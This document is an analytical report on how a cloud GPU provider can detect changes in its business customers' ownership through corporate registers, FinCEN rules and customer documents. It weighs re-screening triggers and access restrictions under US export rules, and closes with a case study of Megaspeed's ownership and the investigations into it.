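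FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of a company that opens an account. The narrowing of the Corporate Transparency Act left this rule in place. Originally, a bank had to identify the owners again whenever the same company opened another account.

On 13 February 2026 FinCEN relaxed this. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank now needs to check only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the information it has, or when its own risk-based procedures call for a check. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

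WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change because collecting the same information repeatedly has "little value". That is true if the owners are the same. But suppose Birch opened its first account in 2025 and opens a second in April 2027, two months after its sale. The old requirement would have made the bank ask about owners again, and it might have found the Chinese group. Under the proposal, the bank can rely on the founders' names from 2025 unless something has made it doubt them.

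The provider can't see the bank's file in either case. It can ask Birch for a copy of the ownership form Birch gave the bank, but under the proposal that form could be years old.

### State company filings

Companies are formed under state law, and most states collect little information about owners. To form an LLC in Delaware, the founders file a certificate with the company's name and the name and address of its registered agent, the local firm that receives legal papers for it. The certificate doesn't have to name any owner or manager. Delaware LLCs file no annual report, and the one that Delaware corporations file names the directors and an officer but not the shareholders.

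If the founders of Birch sign over their interests to the Chinese group, Delaware receives no filing. If the group instead buys Birch by merging a new company into it, which is common when a company has many owners, the parties must file a certificate of merger that names the merging companies. The buyer's company may have been formed for the deal and have a name that doesn't identify the buyer, but the filing still shows that a merger took place. Delaware offers no free feed of such filings and forbids automated searches of its website, so a provider would probably have to pay a filing agent to watch for them.

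Other states record more. An LLC that does business in California must register there and, every two years, file a statement naming its managers, or its members if it has no managers. Anyone can read these statements online. Alaska asks LLCs to list members who own at least 5 percent, and Arizona has asked for those who own 20 percent or more. These filings cover only direct owners, so a statement filed after Birch's sale might name only a Delaware company that the Chinese group owns.

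Suppose Birch has its office in California and filed its statement in November 2026. If the group buys it on 1 February 2027, the next statement isn't due until the end of November 2028, almost 22 months after the sale. If Birch has managers and the group keeps them, that statement will look the same as the last one.

Loans are easier to detect than sales. A lender that takes Birch's assets as security usually files a financing statement with Delaware, because the filing protects its claim against other lenders. The statement is public and names the lender. A provider that searched the filings for Birch's name would probably find a secured loan from the Chinese group, but not the clause that let the group choose Birch's manager.

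### New York's LLC law

New York is the first state to have its own version of the Corporate Transparency Act. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect at the start of 2026, but with a narrower scope than its sponsors intended, according to Pillsbury (2026). The state law uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so the Treasury's exemption for domestic companies also applies in New York.

JD Supra's *The Corporate Transparency Act* describes amendments that the state legislature passed in June 2025 to prevent this, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed them. The law now covers only LLCs formed in another country and registered in New York, so neither Birch nor Alder's holding LLC has to file. A provider couldn't have used the state's database anyway, because it isn't open to the public.

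### Securities filings and contractor records

Listed companies disclose much more. An investor who passes 5 percent of a US-listed company's voting shares must generally report it, within five business days if the investor may seek influence over the company. The company itself must report a change of control within four business days. These filings appear on EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's free database, so a provider can set up automatic alerts for a customer's US-listed parent at almost no cost.

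Private companies appear on EDGAR mainly when they raise money. A company that sells shares or units privately often files a short notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The notice lists directors and senior managers and the amount raised, but not the investors. If Birch issued 150 new units to an investor, as in the first section, the provider could infer from the Form D that Birch's ownership percentages had probably changed. A company usually doesn't file a Form D when its founders sell units they already own.

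Companies that want federal contracts register on SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, and renew every year. They must state their immediate owner and their highest-level owner, which is close to the ultimate parent. This is the most useful US record for the November 2026 licence test, but it exists only for companies that seek federal money. A new owner can avoid updating it by letting the registration lapse, though the lapse would be a reason to ask questions.

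Other agencies learn of foreign purchases but keep the information confidential. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such purchases for national security risks, doesn't publish the notices it receives. If the Chinese group notified the committee before buying Birch, the provider would hear of it only from Birch or the group.

### Paid databases and documents from the customer

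FinCEN suggested that commercial data might partly replace the reports it no longer collects, but it had no estimate of how well. The data are likely to be a poor substitute for reports on private Delaware companies. Vendors can copy shareholder lists from Singapore's register, but Delaware has none, so they have to rely on press releases, news reports, credit files and what the company says about itself.

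The best evidence is in the customer's own files. The provider can use the audit clause in its contract to ask for:

- **The current operating agreement**, with its list of members and their percentages. Delaware LLCs don't file it anywhere, so only the company and its owners have it.
- **Tax forms.** An LLC with two or more owners is usually taxed as a partnership and gives each owner a yearly form, the Schedule K-1, that shows his share of the profits. If one company buys all of Birch, Birch normally stops issuing these forms.
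- **Notice to the tax authorities.** A company has to tell the Internal Revenue Service within 60 days if its "responsible party", the person who controls its funds and assets, changes.

Tax forms are harder to fake consistently than an operating agreement, because the owners use them for their own returns. But the K-1s for 2027 would normally not be due until March 2028, and until then a dishonest customer could send the previous year's agreement and claim that nothing had changed.

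### What a provider would see after each sale

Suppose the Chinese group buys Birch and Alder's holding LLC on 1 February 2027 by purchasing the founders' interests directly. Birch has its office in California, and the holding LLC does no business anywhere. Neither the buyer nor the sellers tell the provider.

| US source | After the sale of Birch | After the sale of Alder's holding LLC |
|---|---|---|
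| FinCEN's database | No report due; closed to providers | No report due; closed to providers |
| Delaware filings | No change | No change |
| Other state filings | Perhaps a new manager or member in California, by November 2028 | None |
| New York's LLC database | No filing | No filing |
| EDGAR | Nothing, unless a listed buyer reports the deal | Nothing, unless a listed buyer reports the deal |
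| SAM.gov | New highest-level owner, if Birch is registered and updates its entry | None |
| Paid databases | An alert, if someone announces the sale | An alert, if someone announces the sale and the vendor links it to Alder |
| Documents on request | New member in the operating agreement; no more K-1s | New member in the LLC's operating agreement; Alder Ltd's own shareholder list unchanged |

The provider might learn nothing about either sale from public US records alone. If it asks for documents, it needs the operating agreement of Alder's holding LLC as well as Alder Ltd's own shareholder list.

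Alder's sale is nevertheless easier to discover than Birch's, because Alder Ltd must report it to the UK register by 15 February 2027, while Birch has no such deadline in any public US register.

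## From a filing to a decision: when to re-screen and what to do with the access

Suppose Alder reports the sale of its holding LLC on the last permitted day, 15 February 2027. The next morning, a provider that follows the UK register sees that founder A is no longer listed as a person with significant control (PSC). The provider then has to find out who replaced him and what to do about the 1,000 GPUs. A workable procedure has six steps:

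1. Match each customer, and each company above it, to its register entry.
2. Compare new filings with the stored ownership record.
3. Grade the event.
4. Ask the customer about it.
5. Repeat the KYC check on the new owners.
6. Decide what access the customer keeps.

Banks already do something similar. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence* (2020), if a bank's monitoring turns up a change of owner that affects a customer's risk, the bank must update the customer's file and reassess the risk. Reviews on a fixed schedule are optional.

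### Matching customers to register entries

The company number is the safest way to match a filing to a customer, but many signup files lack it, or hold only the brand name an engineer typed. The provider's software then has to search by name, and a search for "Alder" might return Alder Group Ltd, Alder Homes Ltd and a dissolved company that once had the same name. Delaware keeps names distinct only within its own register, so a Birch LLC in Delaware may share its name with one in Texas.

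Even matching by company number can fail, because English company numbers have eight characters and often start with a zero, which spreadsheet programs tend to delete.

If a provider matches a customer to the wrong company, it will get alerts about that company and none about the customer. Suppose a provider has 20,000 business customers and has matched 3 percent of them, or 600, to the wrong company. If 5 percent of companies change owner each year, it will miss about 30 ownership changes among its customers and receive about 30 irrelevant alerts. Both percentages are invented. The irrelevant alerts waste an analyst's time but also reveal the bad matches, while the missed changes give no sign of the error.

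The provider can prevent most of these errors by requiring a register extract at signup and checking the company number against the incorporation date and one director's name. It should do the same for every company above the customer in the ownership chain. Alder's holding LLC has a Delaware file number, which a filing agent can use to order the right documents.

Matching people is harder because the UK register publishes only the month and year of birth of a person with significant control, and different Chinese names can look the same in Latin letters. If the new owner of Alder has the same name as someone on a US restriction list, the provider needs a full date of birth or a passport number to tell whether he is the same person.

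### Comparing a filing with the stored record

The provider should compare each filing with the record from its last full check, not with the previous filing. Suppose the Chinese group buys Birch in the three steps from the first section, reaching 20, 30 and 51 percent, and the last full check was at signup. The last two filings show increases of 10 and 21 points over the previous ones, but compared with the signup record, they show the group going from no stake to 30 percent and then to a majority.

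A difference can also come from a correction or from different rules about who counts as an owner. Founder B's absence from the UK register, for instance, means nothing. The analyst should note the reason for dismissing each difference so that the next analyst doesn't have to investigate it again.

### A graded list of triggers

No published standard specifies which changes should trigger re-screening of a cloud customer. The grades below are a proposal and assume that the provider can see changes at every level of the ownership chain, which it often can't for Birch.

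| Grade | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-screen | New majority owner at any level; new ultimate parent; ultimate parent moves its headquarters to a restricted country; someone new can choose the managers; a UK "no PSC" statement replaces a named person | Freeze the quota the same day and repeat the whole KYC check |
| Question to the customer | New owner with 5 to 50 percent; any new owner from a restricted country; merger filing; new secured lender; lapsed LEI or SAM.gov registration; missed identity check | Ask for an explanation and the current ownership documents |
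| Quick look | New director, company name or address; new payment source; jump in GPU use | Spend ten minutes looking for a cause, then record the result |
| No action | Corrected spelling, date or home address | Update the file |

A new majority owner belongs at the top because they can change everything else in the file, including what the GPUs are used for. A new ultimate parent belongs there because it can create a licence requirement. The "no PSC" statement belongs there because Alder would file it if the buyer were a Hong Kong-listed group without a majority owner.

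Companies often replace directors and move offices, so a full check after each such event would overwhelm the provider. But if two quick-look events happen within 90 days of each other, the provider should question the customer, and also do a full re-screen if the account is large.

### Two weak signs together

A new director is weak evidence that a company has been sold, because far more companies replace a director than change hands. Paying from a new bank account is weak evidence for the same reason. Both changes in the same month are stronger evidence, because a new owner might well make both, while few companies do so without a sale.

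Suppose that 5 percent of the 20,000 customers change owner each year, or about 83 a month. Suppose also that half of the sold companies get a new director in the month of the sale and 30 percent get a new payment source, compared with 2 percent and 1 percent of the others. All these rates are invented. In an average month the provider would see:

| Sign | Sold companies | Unsold companies | Chance that the company was sold |
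|---|---|---|---|
| New director | 42 | 398 | 9% |
| New payment source | 25 | 199 | 11% |
| Both, if unrelated | 12.5 | 4 | 76% |
| Both, if a new director often changes banks | 12.5 | 20 | 39% |

The third row assumes that the two events are independent in an unsold company. But a new finance director may move the company's accounts to a bank he prefers, so the last row assumes that 5 percent of unsold companies with a new director also change their payment source, instead of 1 percent. The combination is still about four times as informative as a new director alone.

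A jump in GPU use is weaker evidence, because successful customers also use more as they grow. It matters more when it follows a change of director or payment source, and it also makes it riskier to delay re-screening.

These combinations matter most for Birch, because its sale might not appear in any public US record. The provider's only evidence of the sale may be Birch's payments, account administrators and GPU use, which it sees every day.

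### How many alarms to expect

The number of re-screenings depends on how often customers change owner. The number that are useful also depends on how many of the new owners are restricted, as the November rule defines the term. The table shows what a provider with 20,000 business customers would find in a year if it detected every change. The percentages are invented and deliberately cover a wide range.

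| Customers that change owner each year | Re-screenings | Restricted buyers, if 0.1% of all buyers | If 1% | If 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2 | 20 | 100 |

If 1 percent of buyers are restricted, the provider re-screens 100 customers for each restricted buyer it finds, whether 200 or 2,000 customers change owner. The provider can improve this ratio only by guessing better which buyers are restricted, not by detecting sales better, so a sale to a well-known French company should take an analyst only minutes.

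Merger statistics give only loose limits on the real rates of ownership change. The UK's Office for National Statistics counts takeovers worth at least £1 million, and in the early 2020s it recorded very roughly 1,500 purchases of UK companies a year. That is about 0.1 percent of the 1.4 million or so businesses that had employees. Larger companies are more likely to be bought, though, and if every company bought had at least 50 employees, the rate among the 45,000 or so businesses of that size would be about 3 percent. Cloud customers include many start-ups, which change hands and raise money more often than the average company, so 5 percent a year is possible.

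There is even less evidence on buyers. Chinese investors filed 33 of the 233 full notices (14 percent) that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States received in 2023. That share covers only foreign buyers whose purchases might raise security concerns. Most buyers of American companies are American, so the share among all buyers must be far lower. A provider could get a better figure by checking a year of old UK filings for its own customers to see how many changed owner and who bought them.

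The staffing is manageable if the provider grades events. At four hours per full re-screen, 1,000 changes take 4,000 hours a year, or a little over two full-time analysts. Suppose the same customers also produce 6,000 changes of director, name or address. At ten minutes each, these add 1,000 hours. If the provider treated each as a full re-screen, they would add 24,000 hours, or about 13 more analysts. (The four hours and the 6,000 changes are invented too.)

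A provider can also rank customers by GPU quota. If 200 of the 20,000 customers are allowed to use more than 100 H100s each, only about ten of them will change owner in a year, which is few enough to investigate thoroughly. A buyer would need at least eight of the remaining accounts to exceed the legal threshold. A restricted buyer who wants GPUs would choose from those 200 companies rather than at random, so restricted buyers should turn up among the ten sales more often than the once every ten years that the 1 percent figure implies.

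### The value of a few weeks' delay

From July 2027, EU companies will have up to 28 days to report a new owner. In that time, a customer with 1,000 GPUs can use 672,000 GPU-hours (1,000 × 24 × 28).

OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which it released for anyone to download in August 2025, according to the model card. The 672,000 H100-hours available over the 28 days would cover about a third of that. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2.79 million hours for its V3 model of December 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, of which the 28 days would cover about 2 percent. These models are far behind the frontier of late 2026, and the leading laboratories mostly don't publish such figures for their newest models.

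But a new owner can start from a freely available model instead of training one from scratch. DeepSeek reported that it used about 147,000 H800-hours to turn V3 into R1, its first widely used reasoning model. Birch's GPUs could supply more than four times that in 28 days. A buyer can therefore do significant work before the first filing is due.

| Case | Days before the filing is due | GPU-hours on 1,000 GPUs | Compared with gpt-oss-120b |
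|---|---|---|---|
| UK company that knows of the sale at once | 14 | 336,000 | 16% |
| EU company from July 2027 | 28 | 672,000 | 32% |
| UK company that hears from its new PSC | 42 | 1,008,000 | 48% |
| Hong Kong company in the earlier example | 407 | 9,768,000 | 4.7 times |
| Birch, through its California statement | 668 | 16,032,000 | 7.6 times |

The provider's own delay adds to the time it takes to learn of a sale. The provider learns of Alder's 1 February sale on 16 February, by which time the new owner could have used 360,000 GPU-hours. If the provider then gives Alder a week to send documents and leaves its access unchanged, the new owner could use up to 168,000 more. Working faster would shorten that week but not the first 15 days.

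Backlogs lengthen the delay too. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) lists alerts that nobody reviews in time as one way a bank's anti-money-laundering controls look complete on paper but fail in practice. The article's main case is UBS Financial Services, which FinCEN fined $125 million in August 2026 for wilful failures in its anti-money-laundering programme and its reporting of suspicious activity. UBS also had to re-examine old transactions.

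### Asking the customer and repeating the check

The provider should freeze the customer's quota and save the customer's usage logs before asking about the change of ownership. The question will alert a customer with something to hide, which may then copy out its data or run its GPUs at full capacity while it still can.

Banks face a stricter version of this problem because they must keep their reports of suspicious activity secret from the customer. In September 2026 US regulators clarified how banks can still explain an account restriction or closure to the customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026), the statement signals that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. The secrecy rule doesn't cover a cloud provider's ownership check, so the provider can tell the customer that the register shows a new owner and ask for an explanation.

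Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists useful questions: who holds the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing, where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, whether the customer is an intermediary that provides computing or trains models for a restricted company, and whether the use has changed since the provider installed the chips. Birch's signup answers to most of these questions would be out of date the day after its sale.

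The customer needn't supply every document. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that FinCEN has proposed letting banks take ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies that it is accurate. A cloud provider could do the same by sending Alder an ownership tree from a commercial database and asking a director to sign or correct it. Certifying a false tree would then be a breach of contract, even if nobody could show who drafted it.

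The provider runs the same KYC check as at signup on the new owners at every level up to the ultimate parent. It should also track the computing power allocated to each customer group across linked sites, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends.

### What the provider can do with the access

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
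| Ask for documents | Any unexplained change | Warns a dishonest customer |
| Freeze quota increases | From the first serious alert | Leaves the existing GPUs running |
| Cap use below the threshold | Restricted parent likely or confirmed, and the provider is willing to keep the customer | Leaves the customer with most of its GPUs |
| Suspend access | Documents missing or contradictory, or restricted parent confirmed above the threshold | Stops legitimate work if the provider is wrong |
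| Terminate the contract | The customer lied, or the provider's policy excludes the new owner | Hard to reverse |
| Apply for a licence | The provider wants to serve the new owner above the threshold | BIS may refuse |
| Report to BIS | The provider may already have broken the rule | Exposes the provider to penalties |

Capping a customer's GPUs is less useful than it sounds. Under the November rule, a provider can let a Chinese-owned Alder use 757 H100s without a licence if the provider has no other restricted customers and Alder isn't the site's primary user. That is only 24 percent fewer than Alder's 1,000 GPUs. The rule limits how much computing power a company can use at once but not the total over time, so Alder could still use about 6.6 million GPU-hours in a year, three times what OpenAI reported for training gpt-oss-120b.

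If the provider caps Alder, it should lower Alder's quota as well as monitor its usage. The rule refers to "access", and a customer that uses 700 GPUs but may use 1,000 arguably has access to all 1,000. If the same group also owns Birch, the cautious limit is 757 GPUs for the two combined. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, since sites that share workloads count as one.

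Getting a licence takes time, and the provider should keep the customer under the threshold while the application is pending. The exemption for recommender systems might apply to a Chinese retailer that bought Birch to rank products. But Katten points out that the preamble and the exemption seem to conflict on whether such use needs a licence after 90 days, and recommends checking first.

Whether to report is a decision for lawyers, and Katten recommends speaking to counsel before making a voluntary disclosure to BIS. Continuing as before is risky because US export law also prohibits going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, as BIS notes in its "Know Your Customer" guidance.

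None of these responses recovers computing power the new owner has already used. If he has finished training a model, he can copy its weights (the numbers it learned in training) before the account closes. The November rule removed an unenforced US export control on the weights of advanced models, so the provider can't rely on that control to stop him, although other rules may still apply.

### Suspending early

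The reason to suspend access immediately is that a restricted owner gets 24,000 GPU-hours for each day the provider waits. But most new owners aren't restricted, and an analyst with only a register entry will sometimes be wrong about which ones are.

Suppose a provider re-screens 1,000 customers whose ownership has changed, and 10 of them now have restricted owners. A quick first check flags 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20. If the provider suspends all 29 for ten days while it investigates, and each uses 1,000 GPUs, it denies 2.16 million GPU-hours to customers with restricted owners and 4.8 million to legitimate customers. The error rates are invented, and few customers are that large. Whether the suspensions are justified depends on how much worse an hour of prohibited use is than an hour of lost legitimate work. If the danger is a model with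 military uses, many people would accept the suspensions, but the founders of a start-up that misses a product launch would not.

Early suspension is also especially damaging during a merger. If Birch tells the provider in confidence that a French company will buy it next month, and an automated rule then stops its GPUs, the buyer may be alarmed and the news may leak. Customers would learn not to give advance notice, and the provider would lose its earliest and most reliable source of news about ownership changes. So the provider should let a few named staff handle confidential notices under a secrecy agreement, and keep the details out of the general customer file until the deal is public. Those staff may also have to avoid trading in the shares of any listed company involved.

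A quota freeze avoids most of this harm. Outsiders can't see it, it interrupts no work, and the provider can lift it in a minute. The provider could start with a freeze and set a short deadline for the documents, perhaps three working days for an account above the threshold. It should suspend the account before the deadline only if the evidence already points to a restricted owner, for example if Alder's new PSC entry names a company based in Beijing.

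Suspension need not destroy work either, because a training run normally saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved point. A day's warning lets an honest customer save everything, but it also gives a dishonest one up to 24,000 more GPU-hours. That risk seems acceptable when the evidence is weak, but not when the parent is confirmed.

### The incentive not to look

Because the licence requirement depends on what the provider knows, a provider that never learns that a Chinese group has bought Birch can probably keep renting out the 1,000 GPUs, which bring in about $17.5 million a year. If it checks and finds the sale, it must cut Birch's access or get a licence. This gives a provider that cares only about money a reason not to monitor registers.

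BIS has several ways to deal with this. Its guidance tells companies not to block information that would normally reach them. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* predicted that BIS would rely more in future cases on the part of its definition of knowledge that covers awareness of a high probability. BIS can also write to a company to tell it that specified exports need a licence, and WilmerHale notes that the November rule adds such a power for data centres. A provider that received a letter about Alder could no longer claim ignorance.

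Under the same guidance, though, a company that sees no red flags generally has no duty to check what its customer tells it, unless the regulations expressly require it. A provider that doesn't follow the registers will see fewer red flags. English banking law makes a similar distinction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Dishonest Assistance And Quincecare Claims Brought By Liquidators Of Insolvent Ponzi Scheme* (2026) describes a Court of Appeal ruling that deciding not to enquire into a vague, untargeted suspicion does not amount to "blind-eye knowledge", while deciding not to enquire into a specific one can. Export law uses a different test, but under either one, a provider with an unread alert about Alder is in a worse position than one that never subscribed to alerts.

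The presumption of knowledge in the November rule narrows this gap, because a data centre that can't say who owns its customers may be unable to buy more chips. It works well for a provider that buys GPUs every few months, since each purchase brings new questions. It does little about a provider that has finished building, or one that submits complete but outdated records. National Law Review advises chip suppliers to consider whether their procedures can detect changes in use after delivery. A supplier could go further and require the data centre, as a condition of sale, to update its records of who owns its customers every year.

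The remaining incentive depends largely on how fast the provider can rent the GPUs to someone else. If that takes a month, finding Birch's sale costs the provider about $1.4 million in lost rent. The maximum civil penalty under US export law is usually twice the value of the transaction, which might be $35 million if BIS counted a year of Birch's rent. Ignoring criminal penalties and damage to its reputation, the provider would gain by looking if it thought the chance of being caught and fined that much was above 4 percent. If the GPUs would stand empty for a year, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. The incentive to look is therefore weaker when providers are short of customers.

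BIS could reduce the problem by stating how recent an ownership record must be. A provider with a file from 2024 then couldn't claim to have done enough. BIS could also promise lenient treatment to providers that find a change, restrict access within a few days and report it. Cloud providers have good reason to ask for both while BIS is taking comments on the rule.

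## A test on a real record: the owners of Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres around Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. It was a customer of Nvidia and the server makers, which sold it hardware, and of data-centre owners, which rented it space and electricity. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of its chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegations are unproven.

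Megaspeed's owners changed twice in 2023, and reporters have since published much of what corporate registers hold on the company. We can use this record to test the triggers from the previous section by asking what a supplier or landlord would have noticed, and when.

### Two sales in one year

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group listed in Hong Kong. The group sold it in March 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business*, corporate records list the new shareholder as Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is also the name of the managing director who joined the board on 6 March. 7Road International changed its name to Megaspeed the next day.

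Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, followed in October. Its director took up his post on 31 October and joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks later, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* dates the board change to 10 November, when the managing director left and the Swiftdata director and one other person joined. Swiftdata became Megaspeed's sole owner that month. Four days after the change of ownership, Nvidia appointed Megaspeed as a cloud partner, according to a Financial Express account based on The New York Times.

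| Date | Event | What an outsider could see at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 7Road International is formed | Singapore register |
| March 2023 | Huang Le Limited becomes the owner; new managing director and new name | Singapore register, but not who owns the BVI company |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata is formed | Singapore register, with nothing yet to link it to Megaspeed |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata becomes the owner; the board changes | Singapore register |
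| Four days after that sale | Nvidia appoints Megaspeed as a cloud partner | No register records this |
| 28 December 2023 | One of the two new directors leaves | Singapore register |
| 18 June 2024 | Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, pledges equipment to a company that Alibaba owns | Malaysian register, normally within 30 days |
| End of 2024 | Assets reach almost $3 billion | Annual accounts, normally due by the end of July 2025 |

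### How the accounts of the transfer differ

Financial Express says the November buyer was a Singaporean individual, while Thairath Online, cited in the first section, says it was a Singaporean shell company. Both can be right, because the shell company, Swiftdata, is the legal owner and its director owns all of it. A provider that collected news alerts without checking the register might record two sales instead of one.

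Some accounts also leave out the March sale, so Megaspeed seems to have passed straight from 7Road to its present owner. Others date its founding to 2023, when it took its present name, but it has been the same legal entity since 2015. A screening rule that favours older companies would therefore have treated a business with almost no revenue as an established one.

The sources differ most on who was in charge after November 2023. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that the managing director remained chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers, and Megaspeed says that she left only in August 2025. The list of directors alone would have suggested that she had already gone. She apparently kept at least some control after the shares and the board seat changed hands.

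Her role would matter under Note 3 to the US remote access rule even though she held no Megaspeed shares in her own name, because The Straits Times describes her as a resident of Hong Kong, which counts as part of China. If the rule had existed in 2024, a data centre would probably have had to report her role to a chip supplier.

Singapore's closed register of controllers might have settled the question, and a landlord could have asked Megaspeed for its own entry.

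### Who paid for the growth

Megaspeed's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from almost nothing to $294.3 million, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion.

Swiftdata owned every share of the company, and at the end of 2023 its equity was worth about $10 million on paper. Creditors had funded nearly everything else. Khaleej Times reports an after-tax loss of $20 million for 2024, which would have wiped out that equity unless Swiftdata put in more money.

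Those creditors could be banks, server makers that delivered on credit, or customers that paid in advance, and the published totals don't separate them. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, meaning they found the figures fairly stated. That opinion doesn't cover whether a chip supplier would have been comfortable with the lenders.

One creditor does appear in a public register. Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active in the Malaysian records on 11 November 2026. Apex's filings in Singapore list Alibaba Group Holding as its ultimate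 holding company, so two public registers were enough to link Speedmatrix to Alibaba.

The purpose of the pledge is less clear. Deutsche Welle says that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 through subsidiaries. ABP Live republished the article as *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China*. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed billions of dollars of chip purchases.

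The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was also a major customer, so the pledge may have protected money that Alibaba paid in advance for computing. Business Today, relaying CNN's reading of the Singapore records, says the available information doesn't show how much funding Alibaba provided, what share it owned, if any, or whether it had operational control. The register entry could reflect an ordinary loan, a customer's deposit or something closer to ownership.

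The timing is still suggestive. According to trade records cited by The New York Times, Speedmatrix bought more than $4.8 billion of AI processors and servers between June 2024, the month of the pledge, and February 2026.

Even less is public about the earlier Chinese investors. The Straits Times says that 7Road had ties to state-backed investors. The Singapore register shows that 7Road's shares in the company passed to Huang Le Limited but doesn't give the terms, so an outsider can't tell from it whether 7Road or its investors kept any claim on the company, such as a loan to it or an option to buy it back.

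### Investigations and inspections

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Financial Express dates the start to October 2025, which conflicts with the departments' chronology. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out.

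Since February 2025, Singapore's police and customs have run a separate inquiry into possible false declarations about servers that several companies, including Megaspeed, exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, and they need records from other countries to find out. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the ministry has complained of receiving only limited help from the United States. The investigation of Megaspeed continues.

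Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all found no evidence of illegal chip transfers, according to Financial Express. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its inquiry had found no diversion and that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders.

Nvidia's statement about shareholders matches the Singapore register, but it would be true regardless of who lent the money or gave the instructions. The inspections are better evidence about diversion than about ownership. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and compare serial numbers with sales records, but can't tell from the racks who controls the tenant.

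It is also unclear which companies Nvidia's own ban covered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who worked on export controls, asked whether the "no sell" listing extended to Speedmatrix and the Indonesian subsidiary. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) says that the Commerce Department hasn't answered. Trade data show that an Nvidia baseboard shipped by Megaspeed reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after the ban. Megaspeed could have bought it before the ban, so the shipment doesn't prove that anyone evaded it. But banning one company in a group with seven subsidiaries doesn't necessarily stop sales to the rest of the group.

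### The blacklisting and the landlords

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The US government determined that the companies were acting "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States", according to the agency's Federal Register filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* describes the filing as a final rule that took effect when it was opened for public inspection and was due for publication on 25 November. BIS will presume that it should deny licence applications.

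The other six are Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, two more Malaysian subsidiaries, the Thai subsidiary and Apex. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the inclusion of Apex a mistake and said it had never diverted restricted chips. The article also notes that a listing is a trade measure and doesn't prove a crime.

Megaspeed's 2024 accounts also include subsidiaries in Indonesia, Australia and the United States, none of which is among the seven. Megaspeed owns 99 percent of the Indonesian company and all of the Australian one. If the suspended Affiliates Rule returns in January, the listing will automatically cover both, but not the American company. Until then, a supplier that screens the Indonesian company by name will find no match, though the supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia anyway.

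Commentators disagree about how much the listing adds. McGuire argues that without an extra designation, known as Footnote 4, it will hardly affect purchases of chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the presumption of denial is a real change. Tom's Hardware seems to be right about the most powerful chips.

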